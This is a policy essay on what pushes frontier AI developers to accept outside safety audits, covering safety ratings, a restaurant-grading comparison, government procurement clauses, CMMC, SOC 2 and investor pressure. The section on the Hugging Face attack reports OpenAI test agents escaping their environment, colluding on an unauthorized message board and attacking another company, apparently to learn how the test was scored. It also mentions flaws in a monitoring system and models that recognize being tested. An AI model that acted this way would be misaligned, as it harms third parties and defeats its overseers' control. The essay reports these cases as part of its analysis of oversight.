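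### Whether poor grades changed anyone's behavior

Meta comes closest to being a success for the ratings. It received an F in the first edition of the index, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*, and its score has risen in each edition since July 2025. The Future of Life Institute lists eight outside firms that took part in testing or safety work for Meta's Muse Spark model. But the institute's reviewers linked Meta's change of attitude to new leadership. The institute also noted that several developers updated their safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. There is no public evidence that the grades caused Meta to invite more outsiders.

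Other low-ranked companies withdrew or objected. xAI answered the survey for earlier editions but stopped in 2026, the year its grade fell to an F. Mistral, which came last, told the news agency AFP that the index did not suit its approach to developing models, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. A company that already expects the worst grade has little to lose by ignoring the next survey. The three companies that use outside assessors most have held the top three places throughout, so the index may mostly reflect which companies were already willing to use them.

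### What restaurant grades achieved

There is better evidence on whether public grades change behavior for restaurants than for AI companies. In January 1998 Los Angeles County began issuing restaurants hygiene grades to display in their windows. An A meant a score of at least 90 out of 100, a B 80 to 89, and a C 70 to 79. Some cities made display compulsory and others left it to the owner. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) compared inspection scores, restaurant revenue and hospital admissions before and after grading began.

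Inspection scores rose by about 5%. Revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C. Hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20% compared with the rest of California. The fall in admissions is better evidence of improved hygiene than the rise in scores, because inspectors might have started giving higher scores to kitchens that were no cleaner.

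Sixteen years later, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) challenged it in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. Using more data, they found that the largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness would have fallen afterward anyway. Other counties in the region that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

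The challenge doesn't affect the revenue figures, so the case still suggests that customers respond to a simple grade they see when choosing, but it no longer shows that the grades made anyone safer. AI ratings also have two disadvantages compared with restaurant grades. The Future of Life Institute works mainly from what companies publish, whereas a county inspector can enter a kitchen without the owner's consent. Chatbots also don't show users a grade when they open them, unlike restaurants, which post theirs at the entrance.

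### From the Hugging Face attack to the White House Accord

Incidents can attract far more attention than a report card. From July 11 to 13, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and applications. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on July 20, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

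OpenAI then let METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, work in its offices for six days. On August 26, METR (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 had joined the attack, which seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test was scored. By the definition used here, this investigation was an audit, though it covered only one event.

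In a separate exercise from July 21 to August 11, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher to examine the system OpenAI uses to monitor its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not reveal on their own what OpenAI had redacted.

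On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, in which he committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, who would check whether the company kept its safety commitments and assess its models for misalignment. Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would do the same, and NPR quoted him as speaking of "employee-like access". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no such promise, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026).

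The White House Accord followed on September 29. It calls for an external auditor or evaluator, internal controls and a board committee, as the Associated Press (2026) reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. President Trump called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. Some technology experts objected that it relied heavily on self-regulation, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Mishandling Of Sensitive Information*.

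| Company | Promise in September 2026 | Known action by late November |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Embedded evaluators; the accord | Appointed evaluators from Accenture and six METR researchers |
| OpenAI | Evaluators with "employee-like access"; the accord | Signed agreements with four organizations, with narrower access |
| Google | The accord | Has called for government-overseen audits; no embedded evaluators known |
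| Meta | The accord | No embedded evaluators known |
| xAI | The accord | No embedded evaluators known |

The two companies that made a specific promise have taken visible steps, but the accord has so far led the other three to do little more than sign it.

### The October dismissals

On October 1, OpenAI said it had dismissed three employees for mishandling sensitive information, including in work involving an outside organization that evaluates AI models. The *Wall Street Journal* identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* reported that OpenAI accused them of passing confidential material to an outside safety group, but press reports identified neither the material nor the group. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging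 Face investigation, though the *Wall Street Journal* did not say that this work led to his dismissal.

The three fired researchers responded with an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. According to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026), they denied being the source of a September article about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model. ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) reports that they also feared the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had discouraged colleagues from speaking openly about safety, and that they urged the company to keep its promise to admit outside monitors.

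OpenAI responded on October 9 that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It also said it was finalizing contracts with outside assessors, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*. An outsider cannot decide between the two accounts without seeing the evidence.

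Whoever is right, the dismissals matter for audits because auditors depend on employees to tell them what the documents leave out. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots". Now that three colleagues have lost their jobs over information linked to an outside evaluator, employees will probably say less to the next one unless the company tells them in writing what they may share. Developers, for their part, worry about evaluators taking proprietary information to rivals, Reuters reported in October.

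### Did scandal produce acceptance?

An incident such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on another company could plausibly alarm the public and lead the company responsible to let auditors in, though this may be too simple an account of what happened at OpenAI. Suppose that after an attack the example company's chance of another serious fault doubles to 0.4. Customers already think badly of it, so publishing a fault costs 75 instead of 200, and a successful audit would win back 35 in sales instead of 20. The balance is now 35 + 12 − 15 − 30 = +2, so the company accepts because it has less reputation left to protect and more to regain.

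The scandal may explain why OpenAI went further, with an investigation of a specific failure and a promise of much deeper access, but it cannot explain why OpenAI first admitted outsiders, because the company had worked with outside examiners well before July. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the American government's testers found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product. OpenAI also contributed to METR's *Frontier Risk Report* in May 2026. Even the review of its monitoring system began on July 21, one day after OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, and it is unlikely that anyone arranged such an exercise overnight.

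Comparing companies also weakens the case that incidents drive pledges. Anthropic made the first pledge, although the most notorious incident was OpenAI's. The Straits Times mentions later security incidents involving models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, yet Google has not matched the pledge. All five developers signed the accord, regardless of their record of incidents.

Fear of government action explains some of this better. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had already held back GPT-5.6 in June, before the attack, and had earlier directed Anthropic to restrict two of its models. A developer that had just seen the government hold back a release had good reason to offer outside checks of its own. OpenAI says that its November assessments support its commitments under the accord, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*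 took this as an admission that political pressure had forced it to act. The same week, California sued the company over its safety record.

Planned stock listings could have had a similar effect, since Anthropic has filed to sell shares to the public and investors will ask about its risks. Amodei may also have believed what he wrote, or wanted to reassure staff after Coxon's resignation. Nobody can isolate the effect of the scandal with so few companies and so many pressures in the same few months, so legislators can't assume that the next incident will produce more pledges.

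### When openness attracts the criticism

Reputational pressure can also hurt the companies that are more open about their problems. Outsiders often learn about an AI incident only because a company reports it or lets someone investigate. OpenAI told more than 100 organizations that its systems had been linked to unauthorized activity affecting them, and the figure soon appeared in critical news coverage. NPR cites a report about Anthropic's use of AI to speed up its own research as an example of what outside evaluators have revealed. The report raised concerns about Anthropic, while companies that let no evaluators in gave critics less information to use against them.

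Even expert graders can give a company credit when little information about it is public. When the Future of Life Institute's reviewers assessed how well companies treat whistleblowers, some found too little evidence to judge DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others counted the lack of reported retaliation in the companies' favor.

In the example, this effect can cancel the benefit of the refusal mark, which adds 15 to the balance. Suppose the publicity also makes customers react more strongly to bad news, so that publishing a fault costs 275 instead of 200. The expected cost of an adverse finding then rises from 40 to 55, and the balance returns to −29. A campaign that makes the public more alarmed about AI in general may therefore achieve nothing. Critics have to treat a refusal more harshly than a fault that the company let an auditor find and then repaired.

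One company's disclosure can make it easier for others to disclose. ITPro describes a "wave of admissions" of similar problems after OpenAI's revelations. A company that reports its incidents alongside several others is less likely to be singled out for bad practice.

### Signs that the pressure is failing

A pledge without a date is an early sign that the company may not follow through, because nobody can say when it has broken the pledge. OpenAI took nine weeks to turn Altman's promise into signed agreements. On October 9 it said only that details would come "in the coming weeks". A useful pledge names the auditor, the start date and the date of the first public report.

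A contract can also require less than the company pledged. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed OpenAI's choice of assessors but noted that the company presented its narrower program as fulfilling the accord and did not mention the September 12 pledge. Because the accord is less demanding than the pledge, OpenAI could claim to have kept its word. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development under certain conditions, a trend described in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Keeping the original wording of each pledge and comparing contracts with it would help reveal such changes.

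The third sign is praise for any assessment, however shallow. The institute credited OpenAI with strong external testing, even though OpenAI had told the institute that outside testers finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company.

The example shows why the register should take an audit's depth into account. With the refusal mark in place, the company will accept any audit that catches fewer than about 59% of serious faults, compared with 15% without the mark. But if every audit removes the mark, the company will choose the weakest one, because an audit that catches 10% of serious faults leaves its balance at +16.6, while one that catches 50% leaves it at +3. If the register removed the mark only for audits that catch at least half of serious faults, the company would still accept one.

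## Audits as a condition of sale to governments and businesses

When a government or business refuses to buy unaudited AI systems, developers must accept an audit to sell to it. A developer that declines loses the contract as well as some goodwill.

Suppose a group of government agencies and large businesses offers the example company contracts that would earn it $40 million a year in profit (an invented figure), on condition that it accepts an audit. The company's balance rises from −$29 million to $11 million, so it accepts. Large public buyers often negotiate discounts, which reduce profit, and a contract that brings in $400 million but earns no profit would leave the balance at −$29 million.

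Smaller buyers can also make an audit worthwhile for a company if they all accept the same one. If a hospital's contract is worth 2 in profit, 15 hospitals that accept one audit raise the company's balance from −29 to +1. If each hospital insisted on its own audit, at a further 10 in fees and staff time, each audit would cost more than the contract earned, and the company would do better to lose all 15 contracts.

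### What the clause has to settle

Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits in their purchasing rules, with the strictest requirements for high-stakes uses such as health and defense. The buyer would specify the assurance level, the risks covered and the auditor's accreditation. A clause that requires only "an independent audit" leaves these choices to the supplier.

| Term | What the buyer should specify | What a supplier can do if the clause is silent |
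|---|---|---|
| Scope | The product, the security of the model's weights, release decisions and internal use of models | Submit its best-defended product |
| Assurance level | A minimum, such as AAL-2 | Offer an AAL-1 review |
| Auditor | Relevant expertise, accreditation and independence from the supplier | Hire an undemanding firm |
| Validity | An expiry date and a yearly statement that the conclusions still hold | Present an old report |
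| New audit | Events that require one, such as a major new model, a weakened safeguard or a serious incident | Change the system after the audit |
| Adverse finding | A deadline for repairs, limits on use in the meantime and a right to cancel | Keep selling while it disputes the finding |

An audit's validity period is hard to set because AI systems change so often. Brundage and colleagues propose that an audit's conclusions lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. Auditors would examine slow-changing matters, such as how the company makes safety decisions, at regular intervals and use automated monitoring for settings that can change overnight.

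CMMC, the cybersecurity program for suppliers to the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War), offers a simpler model. According to the department, a supplier that assesses itself keeps its status for three years, but loses it if it fails to confirm its compliance each year. Three years is too long for a frontier developer, which may release several models in that time, but the yearly confirmation would be easy to copy and would make the company responsible if its statement later proved false.

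The same program gives suppliers 180 days to close certain gaps, and such a repair period also affects whether a developer will accept an audit. If the buyers in the example cancel their contracts whenever the auditor finds a serious fault, the company has only an 80% chance of keeping them. The contracts' expected value drops from 40 to 32, and the balance from +11 to +3. A repair period restores both figures. The buyer still needs the power to suspend use immediately, since some faults could injure people within those 180 days.

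### What governments ask of AI suppliers now

The main US federal purchasing rules for AI rely on information from suppliers and on government tests. They do not require developers to commission an outside safety audit.

In December 2025 the Office of Management and Budget, which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-26-04 to carry out an executive order against "ideological biases" in AI. *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that vendors must tell agencies how they build, train and modify their language models. The memorandum exempts national security systems, where a hidden fault could do some of the worst damage.

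The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for many agencies, went further with a clause that took effect on October 19, 2026. It covers purchases in which a language model is a material feature and handles government data. The government may run automated tests of the model for "bias, truthfulness, safety" and other factors, and may suspend its use at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Contractors must report security incidents that may affect government data within 72 hours, according to MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. Neither account mentions a duty to hire an outside auditor, and automated tests of a model don't show how its developer protects it or decides whether to release it. Contractors must check that subcontractors can protect government data, but Legal 500's *GSA's New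 AI Contracting Clause* (2026) notes that contractors may rely on subcontractors' own attestations or existing audit materials.

FedRAMP, the program that authorizes cloud services for federal use, does normally involve an independent security assessor, and the GSA clause generally keeps government data on agreed premises or FedRAMP-authorized services. But even this requirement has been flexible. OpenAI and Anthropic reached federal customers through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for their own accreditation, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic, Google and OpenAI land GSA contract for governmentwide use*. The authorization also covers only data protection, so a model running on an authorized service could still help a criminal design a weapon.

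California's purchasing guidelines, which followed a 2023 executive order, require bidders to disclose generative AI in what they sell and agencies to assess its risks. The UK government's 2024 guidance gives public buyers optional questions to ask bidders about their use of AI. Neither document requires an outside audit of the developer. The EU's model contract clauses for AI come closer, because they let a public buyer audit a high-risk system or have someone else do it. But public bodies don't have to use the clauses, and those that do don't have to exercise their right to audit.

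Whether a purchasing rule improves safety depends on the buyer, and governments can also use their purchasing power against a supplier's safety measures. An early draft of the GSA clause, from March 2026, would have barred AI systems from refusing requests based on the vendor's own policies, according to Mondaq's *GSA's New AI Clause*. The Pentagon had already demanded that one vendor accept "any lawful use" of its system. When the vendor refused, the government designated it a supply chain risk and removed it from GSA's main purchasing schedule.

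### SOC 2 and the demands of business customers

Business customers have already made one kind of outside audit routine in the software industry, though no law requires it. In a SOC 2 report, an accountant examines how a service company protects its customers' data, using criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Many corporate customers will not sign a contract without one, so a young software company often gets its first report when a large customer asks for it.

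A SOC 2 Type 1 report describes the company's controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report tests whether they worked over a period, usually three to twelve months. The criteria cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is required.

SOC 2 spread partly because one report can satisfy hundreds of customers that would otherwise each send their own questionnaire. It also spread because a bad result does the company relatively little harm. Companies usually show the report only to customers who agree to keep it confidential, so criticism in it rarely reaches the press or a rival. In the example, the company would accept the audit even without the new contracts if the loss from an adverse finding fell from 200 to below 55. Confidential reporting could plausibly reduce the loss that much, but the public would learn nothing from the audit.

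Large AI developers hold SOC 2 reports for their business products, which shows that they will accept an outside audit when enough customers insist. But SOC 2 does not test whether a model is dangerous or whether its developer released it responsibly, and customers have less reason to demand such tests. A bank suffers directly if a supplier leaks its clients' data, whereas a chemical attack planned with that supplier's model would mostly harm people who are not the bank's clients.

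A company undergoing a SOC 2 audit chooses its auditor and which categories to include besides security, which is required. A buyer who only checks that a report exists may miss that its scope is narrow or that it lists failed controls. The same would happen with AI audits if purchasing departments only checked for a certificate.

### CMMC and the end of self-attestation

The Defense Department tried to impose outside assessment on a far larger scale. About 200,000 companies supply it, and many keep sensitive information on their own networks. The department has required those that handle "controlled unclassified information", which is sensitive but not secret, to meet 110 security requirements. For years it largely relied on the companies' own statements that they met them. In 2019 the department's inspector general found that suppliers were not applying the requirements consistently, according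 to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress.

A supplier that misreports its compliance can be sued, but often much later. In November 2026 two related contractors, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million to settle allegations that they had failed to meet cybersecurity requirements and submitted inaccurate assessments. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) dates the alleged violations from January 2018, almost nine years before the settlement.

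CMMC, short for Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, was meant to catch such failures before the department awarded a contract. The department created it in 2020 and simplified it after suppliers complained. The final version matched the depth of the check to the sensitivity of the information:

- **Level 1** covers basic contract information. Suppliers assess themselves every year against 15 requirements.
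- **Level 2** covers controlled unclassified information and uses the 110 requirements. If the information is defense-related, an accredited outside firm must assess the supplier every three years.
- **Level 3** covers the most critical information. It adds 24 requirements, and a government team carries out the assessment.

The department planned to phase in the program over 36 months from November 10, 2025. It would start with self-assessments and begin requiring outside certification a year later.

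Cost was one obstacle. The department estimated that an assessment would cost between $4,042 and $117,768, depending on its type, but Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* reports that the Small Business Administration put some companies' compliance costs at close to $600,000. The head of a five-person company told Congress that it had received a quote of just under $200,000, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. That quote included preparation and repairs as well as the assessor's fee, so suppliers were partly blaming the audit for the cost of security measures that their contracts already required.

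The other obstacle was a shortage of assessors. About 80,000 suppliers needed Level 2 certification (Smith, 2026, *GAO Raises Concerns Over CMMC Assessor Capacity Amid Phased Rollout*). By May 2026 there were 103 authorized assessment firms (Host, 2026, *Pentagon Needs More CMMC Third-Party Assessors to Increase Compliance Rates*). If these firms had to assess all 80,000 suppliers every three years, each firm would need to complete about five assessments a week. One industry executive told Host that only about 1% of the companies that needed certification had it.

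On July 13, 2026, four months before outside certification was due to begin, the Department of War suspended it. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), said "prohibitive compliance costs" were driving innovative companies out of defense work. Self-assessments and some government assessments remained. The department then received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and over half supported the suspension, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). The respondents were contractors affected by the program, who had an interest in avoiding its costs. In September the department told contracting officers to remove outside assessment requirements from contracts, and the suspension was still in force in mid-November.

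Cost should be less of a problem for frontier AI. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the defense suppliers, while the leading AI developers can easily afford an audit costing a few million dollars. The shortage of auditors, however, is at least as serious. A buyer who sets a deadline before enough auditors exist will have to postpone it or accept hurried work.

Private buyers may keep requiring audits after a government eases its own requirement. Redspin surveyed defense suppliers in the summer of 2026 and found that 78% already had certification or were still working toward it, according to MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause*. Only 23% of prime contractors, which contract directly with the department and hire other suppliers, said they were relaxing their demands on subcontractors. Redspin sells these assessments, and companies that care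 about certification may have been more likely to respond, so the survey may overstate commitment to certification.

### Waivers and shallow certificates

Even before the suspension, senior officials could waive CMMC's assessment requirement, a power they had held since January 2025. Program staff saw waivers as a way to cope if assessors were scarce, but GAO warned that frequent waivers could undermine the program's purpose.

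A developer that expects a waiver has little reason to accept an audit, because it can refuse and still win the contract. In the example, a company with an even chance of a waiver loses only 20 in expected profit by refusing, and its balance falls to −9. Refusing becomes more profitable than accepting once the chance of a waiver exceeds 27.5%. If the buyers also cancel the contracts of any audited supplier with a serious fault, that threshold falls to 7.5%, because a supplier with a waiver also avoids the risk of cancellation.

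| Buyer's terms | Balance for a thorough audit | What the company does |
|---|---|---|
| No audit required | −29 | Refuses |
| Thorough audit required, no waivers | +11 | Accepts |
| Thorough audit required, half of refusals waived | −9 | Refuses |
| Any certificate accepted, no waivers | +11 | Buys a shallow audit instead, for a balance of +41.6 |

The shallow audit in the last row finds only one serious fault in ten. The buyers could have insisted on a more thorough audit, because the company would still accept one that finds every serious fault.

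Buyers will sometimes have to waive the audit requirement, for example when a hospital needs a system urgently or every qualified auditor is busy. To keep waivers rare, the buyer can require a senior official to sign each one, publish the reasons and set an expiry date. It can also limit what the unaudited system may do, for example by denying it access to patient records. These limits reduce the profit a supplier can earn without an audit.

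### When the buyer has few alternatives

A developer may doubt that a buyer would give up its product over a missing audit. In a hypothetical example, suppose an agency values the assurance from an audit at 10 but would lose 25 by switching to the best audited rival. The agency will probably grant a waiver, and a well-informed developer will wait for it. If a second audited developer offered a model nearly equivalent to the unaudited one, the agency might lose only 5 by switching and could insist on the audit. An audit requirement therefore becomes easier to enforce as more developers accept audits.

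Buyers can strengthen their bargaining position before negotiations start. They can announce an audit requirement a year or two ahead, so that suppliers have time to comply, and avoid building systems that work with only one company's model. Agencies can also purchase jointly, so that a developer that refuses audits loses all of their business instead of one agency's.

Smaller businesses have less power to demand audits, especially when they buy through an intermediary. Mondaq gives the example of a 200-person company that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The company's only agreement with the developer of the underlying model is a standard online contract that it cannot negotiate. If the department demanded an audit of the developer, the company would have no way to get one. The requirement would have to apply to the developer directly, or to the cloud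 platforms that sell its models in bulk.

The federal government has more power than most buyers, but suppliers still influence its terms. GSA's March draft would have banned AI components from outside the United States, but the agency dropped the ban after industry criticism, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements*. Yet the government was willing to remove a vendor from its schedule in the dispute over lawful use. It can evidently do without a supplier when it cares enough about a term, but it has not so far treated outside safety audits as that important.

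### Developers and systems that a clause cannot reach

Brundage and colleagues see purchasing rules as a middle course between doing nothing and requiring audits across the industry, but acknowledge that these rules would leave gaps. Some frontier developers sell nothing to governments. Others, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., which Brundage and colleagues cite, put little emphasis on business customers or on releasing products at all. If the example company had no interest in the contracts worth 40, its balance would stay at −29 however well the buyers drafted their clause.

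A clause limited to the purchased product also leaves out systems that a developer uses only internally. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test at OpenAI, so an audit of the products OpenAI sells could have missed the danger. A buyer can cover internal systems by requiring an audit of the whole organization, but the developer then has to reveal much more to win the same contract. If the wider audit raised the example company's expected cost of leaks from 5 to 20, the balance would fall from +11 to −4, and buyers would need to offer at least another 4 in profit for the company to agree.

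## Pressure from investors and stock-market listing

A developer that sells nothing to governments or businesses still has to raise money for computing power. Investors could refuse to fund it without an audit, or accept a lower return if it is audited. Suppose the example company uses $10 billion of investors' money, and an audit lowers the yearly return they require by 0.1 percentage points (invented figures). The company would save $10 million a year, raising its balance from −$29 million to −$19 million. It would accept the audit only if the reduction reached 0.29 percentage points.

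The saving also depends on what the auditor finds. If a clean result lowers the cost of capital by 0.1 point but a serious fault raises it by the same amount, the company's expected saving is only 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6, and its balance is −23.

For the largest developers, even a slight investor preference for audited companies would be worth a lot. Anthropic raised $107.3 billion in November 2026 from its stock-market listing and an accompanying private share sale, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Reducing the cost of that capital by 0.1 percentage points would save about $107 million a year, many times the likely fee for an AAL-2 audit. A company of that size would also lose far more from an adverse finding than a smaller one would.

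Investors can apply pressure through four channels, which give them very different powers.

| Channel | Who can demand an audit | What happens if the company declines |
|---|---|---|
| Due diligence before a private investment | Any investor, before signing | The investor withdraws, asks for better terms or invests anyway |
| Disclosure at a public listing | Nobody; the company must describe its main risks but need not have its safety work audited | The listing goes ahead |
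| Shareholder proposals and votes | Shareholders who qualify to submit a proposal | Shareholders can vote against directors or sell their shares |
| Lawsuits by misled investors | Nobody in advance, though a settlement could include an audit | The company has less evidence to defend its safety statements |

### Due diligence before a private investment

Due diligence is the investigation an investor makes before committing money. Tomei and colleagues say it covers a company's risk management, cybersecurity and underlying technology, all of which a safety audit could examine. Brundage and colleagues argue that a shared audit would spare investors the cost of each assessing a developer themselves, which matters most to investors without their own AI experts.

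Due diligence may be the easiest route to an audit, because the investor can agree to keep the report confidential. In the example, an adverse finding would lose the company 200. Given the 10 it would save through cheaper capital, the company would accept the audit if confidentiality cut that loss to below 105. As with a SOC 2 report, the public would learn nothing unless the investor also insisted on a published summary.

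However, an investor who wants the deal may not investigate very closely. Tomei and colleagues quote a description of due diligence as meant "to make the buyer comfortable enough to go through with the deal". Investors can also act late, as in their example of the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The spill cost BP $65 billion in cleanup and settlements, and its shares lost 55% of their value. Tomei and colleagues credit investors with forcing BP to disclose its liabilities more fully, but only after the spill.

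Investors can demand more when a company is struggling to raise money. At the start of December 2026, OpenAI was seeking up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It had lowered both targets after investor interest fell short, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Investors in that round are better placed to ask for an audit than buyers of Anthropic's shares were a few weeks earlier.

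### Disclosure duties at a public listing

Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, published the prospectus on October 26 and began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. OpenAI has not listed, but its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that it would be ready to do so in 2027, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*. EconoTimes reports that it is aiming for the first half of that year.

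A prospectus describes a company to people who may buy its shares. Anthropic devoted 93 of its 335 pages to risks, among them the possibility that people harmed by its models would sue, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, who studies listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Some of Anthropic's warnings are unusual all the same:

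- **Release decisions.** Anthropic makes judgment calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.
- **Testing.** In a September draft, Anthropic acknowledged that its models may recognize when they are being tested, which limits its ability to assess their safety. Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk* adds that the draft gave no figure for spending on safety.
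- **Other companies' incidents.** A serious incident at any frontier developer could bring public backlash and sweeping regulation that hurt Anthropic too, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes from a close reading that Anthropic will accept embedded outside evaluators but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does.

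These warnings describe what could go wrong, but not how likely it is or how well the safeguards work, which an auditor could help to establish. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries a notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus". An outside accountant must audit the financial statements in a prospectus, but the law requires no such check of what the company writes about safety.

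The duty to disclose can even discourage an audit shortly before a listing, because the company may have to tell prospective investors about any serious fault it finds. An AAL-2 audit takes months, so OpenAI would have to start one soon to have time to fix any faults before a listing in the first half of 2027.

A company can also go public without showing investors much evidence of outside audits. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in its June 2026 listing, although there is almost no evidence that xAI takes part in such audits. SpaceX's investors were also buying a rocket and satellite business, so they may have given little thought to AI safety.

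### Votes that founders can block

Once a company has listed, its shareholders can put proposals to a vote at the annual meeting. They might ask the board to commission a safety audit and publish a summary. The result usually doesn't bind the board, but directors who ignore a large majority may lose their seats.

This threat is weak when the founders control the vote. Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. If they opposed an audit proposal that every other shareholder supported, it would fail with 49.9%. If 60% of the other votes supported it, the reported total would be only about 30%. Dividing the votes in favor by the votes the founders don't control gives a better measure of support among outside investors.

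Some large investors have no vote. Anthropic issues nonvoting shares mainly to strategic business partners, and Mowshowitz names Google and Amazon among the holders. The Tech Portal puts each company's stake at more than $100 billion. They can still press for an audit in private.

Anthropic's board could order an audit without a shareholder vote. Four of its seven directors are elected by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' returns against the interests of the people affected by what it does, so the directors could defend an audit that cost shareholders money. But Mowshowitz points out that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and he doubts that the Trust is mainly an AI safety body.

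Founder control can also protect an audit program from shareholders who think it slows the company down. On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei promised that Anthropic would "not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The co-founders have enough votes to keep or break that promise whatever other shareholders want.

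### Lawsuits over safety statements

Investors can sue a company that misled them about something important, including safety. Unlike people injured by an AI system, they claim for the money they lost on their shares.

The threat of investor lawsuits gives the example company reasons both for and against an audit. Suppose an incident reveals that the company made a false statement about its safeguards, and investors' claims cost it 400 (an invented figure). An audit that found the fault first would avoid an expected cost of 0.2 × 0.1 × 400 = 8, raising the balance from −29 to −21. But the audit could also reveal that the statement was false. If investors then brought smaller claims costing 100, the expected cost would be 0.2 × 100 = 20, and the balance would fall to −41.

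A company can reduce its exposure more easily by choosing its words carefully. Investors can easily check a statement that outside evaluators tested every model for at least 20 business days before release. It is much harder to disprove a promise like the one Amodei made on the day of the listing, which was to take "as long as is necessary" to have confidence that systems are safe. Prominent warnings also help, because investors who were told that safeguards might fail will find it harder to argue that the company hid the danger. Such warnings offer less protection if the company already knew that a particular safeguard had failed.

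An audit is more useful to a company that wants to make specific claims about safety. If an auditor has confirmed that the company tests each model as it describes, the company can make that claim with less risk of a lawsuit. Investors who want audits could therefore start by asking for specific safety claims, which the company will then have more reason to verify.

### Financial audits before the law required them

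Many listed American companies bought financial audits before the securities laws of 1933 and 1934 required them. Investors may therefore be able to make audits common without a law, at least when the audits protect their own money.

A founder who sells shares but goes on running the company could overstate its profits or spend its money on himself. Buyers who suspect this will pay less for the shares. Because the founder bears that loss, he has a reason to pay for an audit that reassures them. In a hypothetical sale, if suspicion would lower the price by $50 and a $10 audit would remove it, the founder gains $40 by hiring an auditor.

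The comparison holds for only part of a safety audit. Investors have good reason to want a check on how well a company protects its model weights from theft, since the weights are among their most valuable assets. They have less reason to want a check on whether the model could help a criminal make a weapon, because in the example they bear only an eleventh of the harm from an incident (300 of 3,300). An audit designed to satisfy investors would probably examine security more thoroughly than misuse.

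### Whether owners would want a safety audit

An investor who owns shares only in the example company gains or loses from an audit in proportion to the company's own gain or loss. If the company's balance is −29, a well-informed shareholder would also want it to refuse the audit.

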